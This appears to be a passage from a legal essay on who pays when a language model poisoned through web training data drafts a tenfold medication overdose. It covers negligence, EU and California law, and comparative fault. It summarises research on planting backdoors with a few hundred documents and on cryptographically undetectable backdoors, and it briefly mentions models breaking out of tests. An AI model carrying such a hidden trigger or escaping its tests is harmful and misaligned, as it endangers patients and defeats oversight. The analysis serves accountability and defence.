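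Robinson (1985), in *Causing the Conditions of One's Own Defense*, objected to laws that take a defence away from anyone who helped create the need for it. Some American states did so even when that person was not at fault. Suppose a camper van's defective silencer starts a forest fire, and the owner burns a firebreak to contain it. In those states the owner would have no defence of necessity to a charge of arson. More generally, being to blame for causing a condition does not by itself make someone to blame for the later offence. A man who gets drunk and then hurts somebody in a way he had no reason to expect is to blame for being drunk, but not necessarily for the injury as if he had chosen it. Robinson would leave him his defence for the later act and judge the earlier act separately, by asking what his state of mind towards the later offence was when he got drunk.

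Dimock thinks Robinson takes this too far. As she reads him, even someone who creates the condition in order to commit the crime may not be culpable for committing it, and she asks how anyone could be more culpable than that. She is surely right about the woman and the hypnotist. But Dimock also says that a person should have a defence if the result was entirely unforeseen and they never had the state of mind the offence requires. So she and Robinson disagree mostly about people who planned the crime, which neither the company nor the clinic did.

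Alexander (2021) argues in *Causing the Conditions of One's Defense* that there is no theoretical problem to solve, because each act is judged by what the person knew at the time. If Decina knew that his seizures came at two o'clock, and took a passenger he wanted dead for a drive at that hour, he would be a murderer even though he was unconscious when she died. If he knew only that there was a risk, he was culpable when he started to drive, and nothing that happened during the seizure added to his culpability. He would have been just as culpable if no seizure had followed, a consequence that Judge Desmond thought absurd and Alexander accepts. This seems correct as a moral judgment, but it is alarming as a rule for prosecutors, and it could not support a civil claim by itself because nobody can sue for carelessness that hurt no one.

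Robinson's objection means that the company in the clinic example is not responsible for the overdose merely because it was careless with its data. Careless handling of web text might foreseeably lead to gibberish or bad code, but a court must still ask whether the company was careless about patients. That is easy to show if the company advertised the model to hospitals, and much harder if it sold a general model whose terms ruled out medical use.

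### The company never lost control

All of these rules hold people responsible for losing control of themselves, and the company never lost control of itself. If anything did, it was the model, which is not the defendant. Decina's last chance to act came when his hand began to jerk, but the company had many people at work before the overdose, during it and the day after.

A closer human parallel would be an employer that gives a lorry to a driver it knows, or ought to know, to be prone to blackouts. The victim can sue that employer under the ordinary law of negligence, without relying on *actio libera in causa*. The victim has to show that the employer owed a duty to take care, failed to do so, and thereby caused the injury. The automatism cases contribute the habit of working back through the defendant's choices and asking what the defendant knew at each one.

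The difference makes things harder for companies, because they keep making choices about a model after its release. A company that was blameless at release can become careless a year later by ignoring a warning.

In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) defends negligence as the main basis for suing the developers of general-purpose models, largely because it is flexible enough for a technology with so many uses. But Ramakrishnan also argues that the threat of being sued discourages developers from investigating and disclosing the risks of their own models, which society relies on them to do. Rules about prior fault are especially vulnerable to this problem, since a company that runs no tests can truthfully say that it knew of no backdoor. Asking what the company *should* have known partly solves the problem.

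Ramakrishnan proposes another, borrowed from product liability. If a model does something that closely resembles a crime, or that plainly violates legitimate expectations of safe performance, the victim could take the case to a jury without further evidence of carelessness. A tenfold overdose would probably qualify. The company could use its records to defend itself, so it would have a reason to run the tests and keep the results.

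### What anyone could foresee

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, UK AISI and the Alan Turing Institute reported that the number of poisoned documents needed to plant a backdoor hardly grows with the size of the model. Penningtons Law's *Legal perspectives on AI data poisoning* recounts that about 250 were enough in models of up to 13 billion weights. The largest model was trained on more than twenty times as much text as the smallest. Before this report, a developer could reasonably have assumed that an attacker needed to control some fixed share of the training data, which becomes less practical as the data grow.

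For a court, the date of that result matters about as much as its content. A company can say that the sheer scale of its data looked like protection if it finished collecting in 2023, but not if it finished in 2026. The planted backdoor in that study only made models produce gibberish, so the study does not prove that 250 pages could teach a model to multiply drug doses, or that the behavior would survive later training. But a careful developer takes precautions against risks that are likely enough, even if they are unproven.

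However, in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that some backdoors cannot be detected by any practical inspection, if certain standard cryptographic assumptions hold. One of their constructions uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model checks each input for a valid hidden signature and misbehaves only if it finds one. A tester who can run the model but not look inside it cannot find a triggering input in any feasible amount of time, because that would require forging a signature. Another construction tampers with the random numbers used to train certain simple networks. Even an inspector with all the weights and the training data cannot tell the resulting network from one trained without tampering.

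These proofs should give little support to a company in the position of the clinic's supplier that claims it could have done nothing. The attacker in the proofs controls the training, whereas the outsider only left pages on the web. The construction that hides a backdoor even from an inspector who can see the weights covers particular simple training methods, not those used for today's language models. The outsider's trigger was also a reference-number format that a person can read, in pages the developer had in its own archive. The proofs matter far more to someone buying from a developer they don't trust, who might pay for the best inspection available and still miss a backdoor.

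If no inspection can guarantee that a model is clean, failing to find a backdoor is weak evidence of carelessness. It would be fairer to ask whether the developer and deployer took precautions that work even if nobody finds the backdoor.

### From the training data to the first overdose

The table is an analysis of what each party could have known at four moments. The warning in it is hypothetical, because nobody gave one in the clinic example.

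| Moment | What the company could know | What the clinic could know |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Strangers can publish text that it will collect, and a few hundred documents may be enough | Nothing about this model |
| At release and purchase | What its filters and tests found, and that ordinary tests would probably miss a trigger | Where the model came from, if it asked; that any model can get a dose wrong |
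| After a warning | That this model may have a backdoor, and perhaps what sets it off | The same, but only if someone passes the warning on |
| After a first incident | The letter, the order and the replay results, if the clinic shares them | That its own system drafted an overdose after a particular letter |

Before training, the company's main precaution is to know where its text comes from. Penningtons Law recommends a provenance register for every dataset, especially for anything from the open web. A register lets the company trace poisoned data to its source later and remove everything else from that source, though it does not keep poisoned data out. The firm points out that poisoned data often force a developer to retrain a model instead of patching it, so preventing poisoning usually costs less than repairing the model.

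Should the company have noticed the outsider's pages? If they paired the format with impossible doses of many drugs, they look absurd side by side. The company's software met them scattered among billions of others, and almost anything looks obvious to somebody who already knows the format. Still, a developer that means to sell to hospitals could compare the doses in its medical text with a standard reference, and could look twice at bursts of similar pages from new accounts. (Penningtons Law also suggests a maximum age for training documents. That may keep a model up to date, but it would do nothing against pages uploaded last week.)

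At release, the company can run the available detection tools, though they are imperfect, and tell customers what it did and did not test for. The clinic can ask about the data, check that its copy of the model matches the developer's, and negotiate terms before it signs. The terms Penningtons Law recommends include audit rights, warranties about the data and deadlines for reporting incidents.

The clinic's most useful precaution is to limit what the model can do. The clinic can let the model draft orders but not send them, have ordinary software reject any dose above a set maximum, and have a pharmacist read the remaining orders. The clinic has reason to do this even if it knows nothing about backdoors, because models without them also make mistakes.

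*Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963) supports the point. Post Office workers had left paraffin lamps around an open manhole, and a boy knocked one into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. The House of Lords held that the Post Office was still liable even though the explosion was unforeseeable, because it was foreseeable that a child might burn himself on a lamp. A dangerous dose is likewise a foreseeable result of letting software draft medication orders, whatever causes the error. "We could not have known about the backdoor" is therefore a good answer to a patient's claim that the clinic should have found it, but not to a claim that somebody should have checked the dose.

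Neither check is perfect. A maximum dose set for adults will not protect a small child whose correct dose is a tenth of it. Pharmacists know to look for tenfold errors, since a misplaced decimal point can cause them, but after months of good drafts a tired pharmacist may start approving orders at a glance. A clinic that relies on human checks has to give pharmacists enough time to examine each draft and reject it if it is wrong.

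Suppose that, some weeks before the overdose, a researcher had warned the company in writing that reference numbers in a certain format make the model multiply doses. The company could test this in an afternoon. Once it had confirmed the effect, it would know about its model roughly what Decina knew about himself. It could block the format, alert every customer, or withdraw the model until it had a repaired version. Continuing to sell the model in the meantime would be very hard to defend. A vaguer warning, such as an anonymous boast about poisoning medical websites, would justify a search but perhaps not a withdrawal. If customers have downloaded the weights, the company cannot recall them. It can only warn people, so the clinic's contract should require it to do so quickly.

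A criminal charge also becomes realistic once a warning is confirmed. English law has no general offence of injuring someone through carelessness, although health and safety law can punish an organisation that exposes patients to avoidable risk. If the patient had died, the company could face a charge of corporate manslaughter. The prosecution would have to prove that the company grossly breached its duty and that the way senior managers organised its work played a substantial part in the breach. The danger would be real if managers had read the researcher's letter and kept selling, but not if they had merely bought a mediocre data filter.

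After a first overdose, the clinic should stop using the model and tell the company. The company should warn its other customers before it is certain of the cause, because another patient could be harmed while it investigates. But English negligence law gives the clinic little incentive to report what it has learned. The law rarely makes anyone liable for failing to protect strangers, so if the clinic stays silent, a patient injured at another clinic may have no claim against the first clinic.

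### When a screen is worth its price

The best-known formula for reasonable care comes from the American judge Learned Hand, who used it in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947) to decide whether the owner of a runaway barge should have kept someone on board. A party is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the harm the precaution can be expected to prevent. This is written as B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm and L is the size of the loss.

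Suppose there is a 0.5 per cent chance that the company's model has a backdoor that will hurt people. If it does, 100 patients across all of its customers will each lose 400,000, which is 40 million altogether. The expected loss is:

0.005 × 40,000,000 = 200,000

A screen for backdoors costs 150,000 and is worth buying if it catches more than 75 per cent of them. At 80 per cent, it prevents an expected loss of 160,000, but at 60 per cent it prevents only 120,000.

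Nobody knows the real figures. Detection tools have done well on backdoors that researchers planted, but no one has measured how many real ones they would catch, so each side's expert could pick a detection rate that suits the client. The 0.5 per cent chance is even less certain. If it were 1 per cent, the screen that catches 60 per cent would prevent expected losses of 240,000 and easily pay for itself. The formula is therefore more useful for identifying what the parties disagree about than for resolving the disagreement.

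A warning can change which precautions a company should reasonably take. If the researcher's letter raises the chance of a harmful backdoor to 10 per cent, the expected loss becomes 4 million, and even a poor screen that catches one backdoor in twenty is worth 200,000. A month earlier, before the letter arrived, the company could reasonably have declined to buy the same screen.

The clinic's calculation is different because it has only its own patients to protect. Suppose it expects one injury if the backdoor exists. Its expected loss is then 0.5 per cent of 400,000, or 2,000, and no court would expect it to spend 150,000 on a screen. A dose limit that costs 1,000 to set up and stops nine overdoses in ten would prevent 1,800 of that loss, so it would be worth its cost even if it prevented no ordinary mistakes. It makes sense for the developer to do the screening, since one screen protects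 every customer, and for each clinic to check its own doses.

To win, the patient must prove both carelessness and that the missing precaution would more likely than not have prevented the injury. After the warning, a screen that catches 40 per cent of backdoors would prevent an expected loss of 1.6 million at a cost of 150,000, so skipping it is plainly careless. But at that rate it would probably have missed this backdoor, and the patient could lose on that ground. A screen that catches 60 per cent would probably have caught the backdoor, but before the warning the company was entitled not to buy it. A good lawyer would spend less time on screens and more on the dose limit, which was cheap and would very probably have prevented the injury.

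### Cyanide in Bronxville

On the night of 7 February 1986, Diane Elsroth took two Tylenol capsules for a headache at her boyfriend's family home. They contained cyanide, and she died. His mother had bought them that week from an A&P supermarket in Bronxville, New York. Someone the police never identified had apparently opened a package with three protections against tampering, poisoned some of the capsules, resealed it and put it on the shop's shelf.

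Elsroth's estate sued the manufacturer and the supermarket. In *Elsroth v. Johnson & Johnson* (1988), the United States District Court for the Southern District of New York dismissed every claim without a trial. The danger was known, because poisoned Tylenol had already killed people around Chicago in 1982. But Judge Goettel held that there is ordinarily no duty to anticipate and prevent a stranger's crime. He compared the manufacturer to the makers of fast cars that burglars use to get away. The federal regulator had concluded that tamper-proof packaging was impossible, and the manufacturer had used three of the protections on the regulator's list. The estate had not named a feasible package that would have been safer.

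The company in the clinic example would cite this case, and it would help a developer whose finished model an intruder altered on someone else's hosting platform. It helps much less with poisoned training data, because the court treated it as crucial that the tampering happened after the capsules left the manufacturer's control. The outsider's pages entered the training data before there was a product. That more closely resembles a stranger dropping cyanide into a barrel of ingredients that the factory had collected from the street.

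The Bronxville investigators' reasoning would also work for models. They found a second poisoned bottle in another shop in the village. The two bottles came from different batches, made in different places, and nothing else from either batch was contaminated, so the factories seemed a less likely source of the poison. Similarly, if only the clinic's copy of the model multiplies doses, somebody probably tampered with that copy, but if every customer's copy does so, the backdoor was there when the company released the model.

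Elsroth's estate also argued that the manufacturer should have warned buyers that the packaging was not tamper-proof. The court answered that a warning would have changed nothing, because no over-the-counter painkiller had tamper-proof packaging and buyers had no safer choice. A developer could make the same argument, since every model trained on the web carries some risk of poisoning. But a clinic that receives such a warning does have a safer choice, because it can keep the model and add a dose limit.

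### What the EU's AI Act adds

Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act makes some of these precautions law. It requires high-risk AI systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to alter their output, including, "where appropriate", through measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning and the poisoning of pre-trained components. Once that article applies, a provider can hardly call poisoning unforeseeable. But the words "where appropriate" still leave room for an argument about cost much like Learned Hand's.

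Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that the system is dangerous, they must suspend it and tell the provider and the authorities. They must also report serious incidents immediately. This reporting duty fills a gap in negligence law when a clinic would rather keep quiet. An investigator needs the logs to replay the incident.

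Neither article applies yet. Amendments that the EU agreed in 2026 moved the start date from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for those in products that already have their own safety laws. Software that drafts medication orders would probably count as a medical device, so the 2028 date would apply to it. Until then, a court could treat the two articles as evidence of what careful organisations do. The court in *Elsroth* used the American packaging rules in a similar way, though the manufacturer in that case had complied with the rules and they helped its defence.

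The clinic's duties may go beyond those in Article 26. Under Article 25, anyone who gives a general-purpose system a high-risk purpose becomes its provider. If the company sold a general model and the clinic turned it into a tool for drafting medication orders, the clinic itself could owe the Article 15 duties, including the one on poisoned training data. The clinic has never seen that data and, without a right to audit the company, may never be able to see it.

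## Dividing the loss among the three

Suppose the patient has lost 400,000, and a civil court has found that the company was careless with its training data, the clinic was careless about checking doses, and an unknown outsider planted the backdoor. The court must still decide whether the company or the clinic has a complete defence, how much of the fault belongs to each of the three, and who pays the outsider's share if the police never find them. That last decision could change the patient's compensation by up to 240,000.

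### Blaming the machine in California

California's Civil Code section 1714.46, in force since January 2026, removes one possible defence. A defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence that allegedly harmed the plaintiff may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". The section covers both the company, which developed the clinic's model, and the clinic, which modified and used it.

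Defendants keep every other defence. They can still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability, and about the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". (Comparative fault is the system in which a court gives each party to blame a percentage.)

The Senate added that second part late, after the industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had objected to an earlier version of the bill that had only the ban. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) records their fear that a court might exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence that somebody else was at fault. The committee replied that the bill only stopped defendants from claiming that the AI had caused the harm on its own. The added text gives much the same assurance.

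The legislature was banning an argument that nobody had yet used to win a case. In the committee's one example, Air Canada refused to honour a bereavement discount that its chatbot had promised a passenger. The airline told a tribunal that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity", but the tribunal ordered the airline to pay the passenger $812. The California State Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) explains why legislators were still worried. In American negligence law, a defendant can escape liability if an independent force breaks the causal chain between its carelessness and the harm, and a company might one day persuade a court that its AI was such a force.

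### "A poisoner made it do it"

The company in the clinic example would rather blame the outsider than the model, and section 1714.46 does not mention poisoners.

The patient's lawyer would say that the section bars this argument too. The outsider did nothing on the day of the overdose. The model read the letter and wrote the order with nobody directing it, which fits the section's definition of AI as a system that infers from its input how to generate output. On this view, the company is still blaming its machine and has only added an explanation of how the machine came to be that way. The lawyer could also point to the bill's author, who wanted "a legal entity held to account" when AI breaks the law. If the company's argument succeeds and the outsider is never found, no legal entity will be held to account.

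The company would answer that "autonomously" means without anyone else's control, whereas someone who blames a poisoner is claiming that a human being arranged for the model to do what it did. The poisoner is also a "person", so the Senate's amendment protects evidence of the poisoner's fault.

The company's reading of the words is persuasive, but it helps the company less than it might hope. Whether or not there was a poisoner, the section bars the argument that the model acted on its own once the letter arrived, so that nobody who built it is responsible. The section does admit evidence that the outsider deserves most of the fault, but the result is a percentage division of fault. The company may also argue that a stranger's deliberate crime broke the chain of causation. The section allows that argument too, but it is weak if the crime was foreseeable, and the 2025 research on how few documents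 a poisoner needs makes poisoning hard to call unforeseeable. The argument is weaker still for the clinic, which should have expected wrong doses whatever their source.

A lawyer borrowing from automatism would argue that the model had no control over what it wrote. This argument doesn't fit the section well, since an automaton is close to the opposite of something autonomous, but a court would probably see it as another way of shifting responsibility from the defendant to the machine. The argument should fail even without the section, because the patient is suing the company and the clinic for their own carelessness.

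### Who pays the outsider's share

Suppose, using invented figures, that the court assigns 60 per cent of the fault to the outsider, 25 per cent to the company and 15 per cent to the clinic. The patient's loss of 400,000 consists of 300,000 in economic loss, such as medical bills and lost earnings, and 100,000 for pain and other non-economic harm.

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own share. The company pays 100,000 and the clinic 60,000, and the patient does not recover the outsider's 240,000. Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect the whole 400,000 from either the company or the clinic. An intermediate rule makes defendants jointly liable for economic loss only. The patient then recovers the full 300,000 of economic loss, plus the company and clinic's combined 40 per cent share of the other 100,000, for a total of 340,000.

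| Rule | Patient receives | Company's final cost | Clinic's final cost | Patient's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each pays only its share | 160,000 | 100,000 | 60,000 | 240,000 |
| Joint for economic loss only | 340,000 | 212,500 | 127,500 | 60,000 |
| Fully joint | 400,000 | 250,000 | 150,000 | 0 |

The final costs are based on the company and the clinic dividing any jointly owed money in proportion to their fault. The company's part is 25 / (25 + 15), or 62.5 per cent. They could instead split the outsider's 240,000 equally, and the company would then pay 220,000 and the clinic 180,000. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* that proportional division is much more common in American law. In one of their examples, *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, a Californian court rejected an equal split and raised the solvent defendants' shares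 from 10 and 40 per cent to 20 and 80.

All this assumes that both defendants can pay. If the company is bankrupt, the clinic, with 15 per cent of the fault, would owe 400,000 under a fully joint rule, 315,000 under the middle rule and 60,000 under several liability. This is the main complaint against joint liability, and it is a fair one. But somebody has to bear the shortfall, and the patient is the only one who was not at fault.

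English law follows the fully joint rule when several wrongdoers cause one indivisible injury, and a court then divides the cost between them as it thinks just. American states vary, and some make a defendant jointly liable only if it bears more than half the fault. That rule would not help this patient, because only the outsider bears that much. Under a proposed federal law, the AI LEAD Act, a deployer could be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, and could then try to recover the developer's share from it, according to Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*.

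### California's exceptions

California uses the middle rule. Voters adopted it in 1986 as Proposition 51, now section 1431.2 of the Civil Code, and courts have since decided who can rely on it.

A careless defendant can be liable for only its own share of the non-economic loss, even when the main culprit acted deliberately. In *Weidenfeller v. Star & Garter* (1991), a man sued a bar over an attack on its premises. The jury put 75 per cent of the fault on the attacker, 20 per cent on the bar and 5 per cent on the man, so the bar owed only 20 per cent of the non-economic loss. The company and the clinic would cite this case.

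The rule does not help the attacker, because the state's Supreme Court held in *B.B. v. County of Los Angeles* (2020) that someone who commits an intentional wrong cannot use it to reduce what they owe. If the police found the attacker, the patient could therefore demand all 400,000 from the attacker, but might not collect much of it. While the attacker is missing, the patient can collect nothing from them.

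Another exception prevents companies that made and sold the same defective product from reducing their liability by blaming one another, as a Californian appeal court held in *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle* (1997). If a court treated the model as a product, the company could not shift part of the non-economic loss to a reseller. But the outsider was not part of the chain of makers and sellers, so the company could probably still avoid paying the outsider's 60 per cent. An employer is also liable for the whole of a careless employee's share, which would matter if a nurse at the clinic had missed the error. None of these exceptions would clearly allow the patient to recover the missing 60,000.

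The American Law Institute's *Restatement* on dividing liability recommends instead that a defendant whose fault lay in failing to protect someone from the specific risk of a deliberate wrong should also owe the wrongdoer's share. The company's fault was failing to guard against poisoning, so even in a state with several liability it would owe 85 per cent, or 340,000. The clinic's fault was failing to check doses, a precaution not specifically aimed at deliberate wrongs, so it would owe only its own 60,000. The patient would recover the full loss, and the company, which was best placed to keep poisoned text out, would pay most of it.

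### After a warning

Now suppose the company had confirmed the researcher's warning and told every customer to block reference numbers in the dangerous format, but the clinic had done nothing. A court might then put 50 per cent of the fault on the outsider, 10 per cent on the company and 40 per cent on the clinic.

| Rule | Patient receives | Company's final cost | Clinic's final cost |
|---|---|---|---|
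| Each pays only its share | 200,000 | 40,000 | 160,000 |
| Joint for economic loss only | 350,000 | 70,000 | 280,000 |
| Fully joint | 400,000 | 80,000 | 320,000 |

The company's cost falls by about two thirds under every rule, which is a good reason to send warnings promptly. (It might fall to nothing if the court decided that ignoring so clear a warning broke the chain of causation.)

The outsider's share drops by 10 points, even though they did the same thing in both versions, because the percentages have to add up to 100. Under several liability, the patient therefore recovers 40,000 more, since that fault has moved from the missing outsider to a party who can pay. A patient whose clinic ignored a warning thus recovers more than one whose clinic was only a little careless, although the injury is identical. Fully joint liability avoids this difference.

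### The European directive

In the European Union, the patient may not have to prove carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for the harm their defective products cause, however careful they were.

The new directive covers products first put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The original wording was "after 9 December", as the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024) shows, while the 1985 directive was to cover products from before that date. Neither directive would have covered a product launched on 9 December, and a correction in May 2026 closed this gap. If the company had put the clinic's model on the market in the summer of 2026, the 1985 directive would still govern the claim.

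The new directive counts software as a product. Its introductory notes treat the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer, according to DataGuidance's legal news item *EU*. Free and open-source software developed and supplied outside a business is exempt. A hobbyist who gives away a model is therefore exempt, but a company that builds a commercial product on that model is liable for the whole product, including the free part.

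Only human beings can claim under the directive, and they can claim for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, or the loss of data that they do not use for work. The clinic could not use it to recover its own lost income. The patient could claim the 300,000, and could claim the other 100,000 as far as national law allows compensation for such harm.

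A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take account of "safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements", so a model's vulnerability to tampering can help show that it is defective. The patient has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive requires courts to presume a defect in some cases. One is where the harm came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use, which fairly describes a tenfold overdose after a routine letter. The others are where the company breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent such harm, or fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to hand over. A company that withheld its training archive despite such an order would therefore face a presumption that its model was defective. It could still try to rebut any of these presumptions.

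Under Article 13, a third party's act that helped to cause the damage does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The company could prove every detail of the poisoning and still owe the patient the full amount. It could escape liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market, as when an intruder alters a copy on somebody else's hosting platform, unless the defect came from software, or from a missing safety update, that was still within the company's control.

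The company's best remaining argument is that nobody could have discovered the defect. Manufacturers are exempt if the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover it. When the EU's Court of Justice considered the 1985 version of this defence in 1997, it held that the test is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not ordinary industry practice. The company would argue that no existing tool could reliably find an arbitrary reference format among all possible inputs. The patient would argue that the poisoned pages were in the company's own archive, in readable text. It is hard to predict which view a court would prefer, because "could be discovered" might mean that a search was possible or that a search had a realistic chance of success. The company would have a much stronger defence if the backdoor were of the cryptographic kind that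 Goldwasser and her co-authors described.

Two other provisions weaken the defence. The relevant period lasts as long as the manufacturer controls the product, and being able to send updates counts as control, so a scanner that appears a year after the sale may count against the company. Member states may also keep existing laws that deny manufacturers this defence, or introduce such laws for particular kinds of product.

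The clinic might also count as a manufacturer. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control, and then puts it into service, takes on a manufacturer's liability. Turning a general model into a tool for medication orders could count as a substantial modification if the company had not foreseen that use and the change made the model more dangerous. The clinic would have a defence if the defect was in a part of the product that its modification did not affect. That test is hard to apply literally, since fine-tuning may alter every weight. But the clinic's replays showed the same overdoses in the company's original model, and a sensible court would accept that as enough to establish the defence.

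If both are liable, they are jointly and severally liable, and no contract can limit what either owes the patient. Whoever pays can then pursue the other under national law, where fault may matter again and the loss could again be split 250,000 to 150,000. However, a manufacturer that builds a small software firm's component into its own product cannot recover from that firm if it agreed in the contract not to.

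Under the directive, the right to claim normally expires ten years after the product went on the market. The limit is 25 years if the injury was slow to appear, but this may not apply to a dormant backdoor, because the defect is hidden while the injury it causes may be immediate. A poisoner who chose a trigger date eleven years ahead could therefore leave the victims with no claim under the directive, unless a later substantial modification had restarted the ten-year period.

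### Where jurors put the machine's share

In American trials, juries usually set each party's percentage of fault, and some jurors will feel that the machine deserves a share. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to that blame when the law doesn't let jurors assign it to the machine.

The researchers recruited 199 people in the United States and gave each of them two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business files. Every case had a victim, a company that ran the AI system, and a user who prompted it. Participants first divided the fault among those three and the AI system. They were then told that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and were asked to divide the fault again. In the last round, they learned a set of payment rules and gave their percentages once more, with a calculator showing how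 much each party would pay.

Thirty-six per cent of the participants gave the AI system some of the fault in at least one case. Those who credited everyday AI systems with planning or feelings were hardly more likely to do so.

In the manuscript case, three participants each put 10 per cent on the victim, 40 on the company, 35 on the user and 15 on the AI. When the AI was removed, they divided the total differently. One gave the AI's 15 points to the company. Another increased the remaining shares proportionally, to 12 per cent for the victim, 47 for the company and 41 for the user. The third put 25 per cent on the victim, 30 on the company and 45 on the user, which reduced the company's share.

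The researchers call this "blame leakage". Of the 97 answers that blamed the AI, 71 (73 per cent) moved some of the AI's share to the victim or the user. That count includes every answer in which the company didn't absorb the whole share, even if the person just scaled up the remaining shares in proportion. If scaling is treated as neutral, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27 per cent). Even that may be a little high, because the study had no group that answered twice with the AI left in, so some of the changes could just be people changing their minds.

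None of the cases had a criminal outsider, to whom a juror could easily assign spare blame. Suppose a juror in the clinic case wants to assign 50 per cent of the blame to the outsider, 20 to the company, 10 to the clinic and 20 to the model. If each party pays only its share, the patient collects 200,000 from the company and the clinic when the model's 20 points go to either of them, 150,000 when the juror scales up everyone's share, and 120,000 when the points go to the outsider. A defence lawyer who described the model as the outsider's puppet would be encouraging the juror to give the points to the outsider. Automatism may be no defence for the company, but that description could still cost the patient 80,000, though it would cost nothing under fully joint liability.

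The law could also decide who bears the model's share of the fault by treating the model as an employee. Nguyen and colleagues cite *Spencer v. Johnson*, in which a Pennsylvania jury put 19 per cent of the fault on an employee and 45 per cent on the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total, 64 per cent, put the employer above the state's 60 per cent threshold for joint liability.

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for anyone who carelessly deploys or uses generative AI. One objection is that sympathetic jurors might invent a little fault for a rich company so that it has to pay everyone's share. The last round of the experiment offers some evidence against this. When a rule had a threshold, only 10 of 258 answers crossed it after participants learned the rule, compared with 3 of 131 among participants who had not been told of it. One participant cut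 the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to preserve the victim's compensation, while repeating otherwise the same explanation. However, the study was too small to rule out a moderate effect, and participants answered alone online rather than deliberating as a jury.

The proposal would not help victims who are themselves left with the AI's share of the blame. It also covers only harm from unintentional acts, so a legislature adopting it would have to decide whether to include a deliberate poisoner's share.

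### Layers of intent

Juries might do better with a method for setting the percentages. Hilbert (2026), in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*, offers one based on how developers build AI systems. It divides the work into five layers, numbered from 0, and traces the human intentions in each:

- Layer 0 is the choice of what the system optimises for.
- Layer 1 is training, including the selection of data.
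- Layer 2 is deployment, with its instructions, safeguards and choice of audience.
- Layer 3 is what the user asks for.
- Layer 4 is the continuing duty to watch for harm and correct it.

For each layer, a court would ask whether the conduct was attributable to a particular party, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and what share of the responsibility follows. The more specifically a party intended the harmful output, the more responsible that party is. Hilbert compares a language model to a die with a huge number of sides. Someone who loads a die is responsible for the number that comes up, while the maker of a fair die chose only the odds and is responsible for risks it knew or should have known about.

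The outsider in the clinic example planted the backdoor and wanted this output, so Hilbert's method would give them a large share of the loss, probably more than 60 per cent. The company chose the data at layer 1 and the clinic chose the safeguards at layer 2, but neither intended a tenfold dose. This seems right as a moral ranking, but in a state with several liability it would leave the patient worse off, because the most blameworthy party cannot be found. Hilbert assumes that an identifiable person is responsible for every layer, which is clearly not the case when the data is poisoned through the open web.

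Hilbert accepts that the framework has a gap for supply chains with many parties, and notes that joint and several liability applies where nobody can separate the contributions. He also suggests borrowing from other fields. American law on polluted sites makes each contributor prove that it is responsible for only its part. The United States also taxes every dose of certain vaccines to compensate people they may have injured, and nuclear operators pay into a common insurance pool. A similar fund would suit the outsider's share better than any percentage. If the company had 1,000 customers, a levy of 240 on each would cover the missing 240,000, and neither the patient nor a slightly careless clinic would have to bear it.

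### A draft in Congress

A bill proposed in Washington would put more of the burden on developers. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, published an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act, or SAFE AI Act, on 19 November 2026. The outline includes safety requirements for the most advanced models and civil penalties for violations (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). A later discussion draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

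The patient is a third party, and the company did not intend the overdose. But the outsider did, and the company could argue that an action somebody planned is not an unintended one. That result would be perverse, because developers would be liable for accidents but not for sabotage they had failed to prevent. "Against" is also an odd word for a drug order that the model drafted for its own user's patient. It fits better with the incidents Jacobs mentions, in which models broke out of tests and hacked other companies. The sponsors could resolve both doubts by stating that only the developer's intention counts and that the clause covers anyone the model injures.

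As of 4 December 2026 the Act was still a discussion draft, and Beyer had said its sponsors were seeking comments. Even if Congress passed it, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. It would leave stronger state laws in place, so defendants in California would still be unable to plead that their AI acted autonomously.
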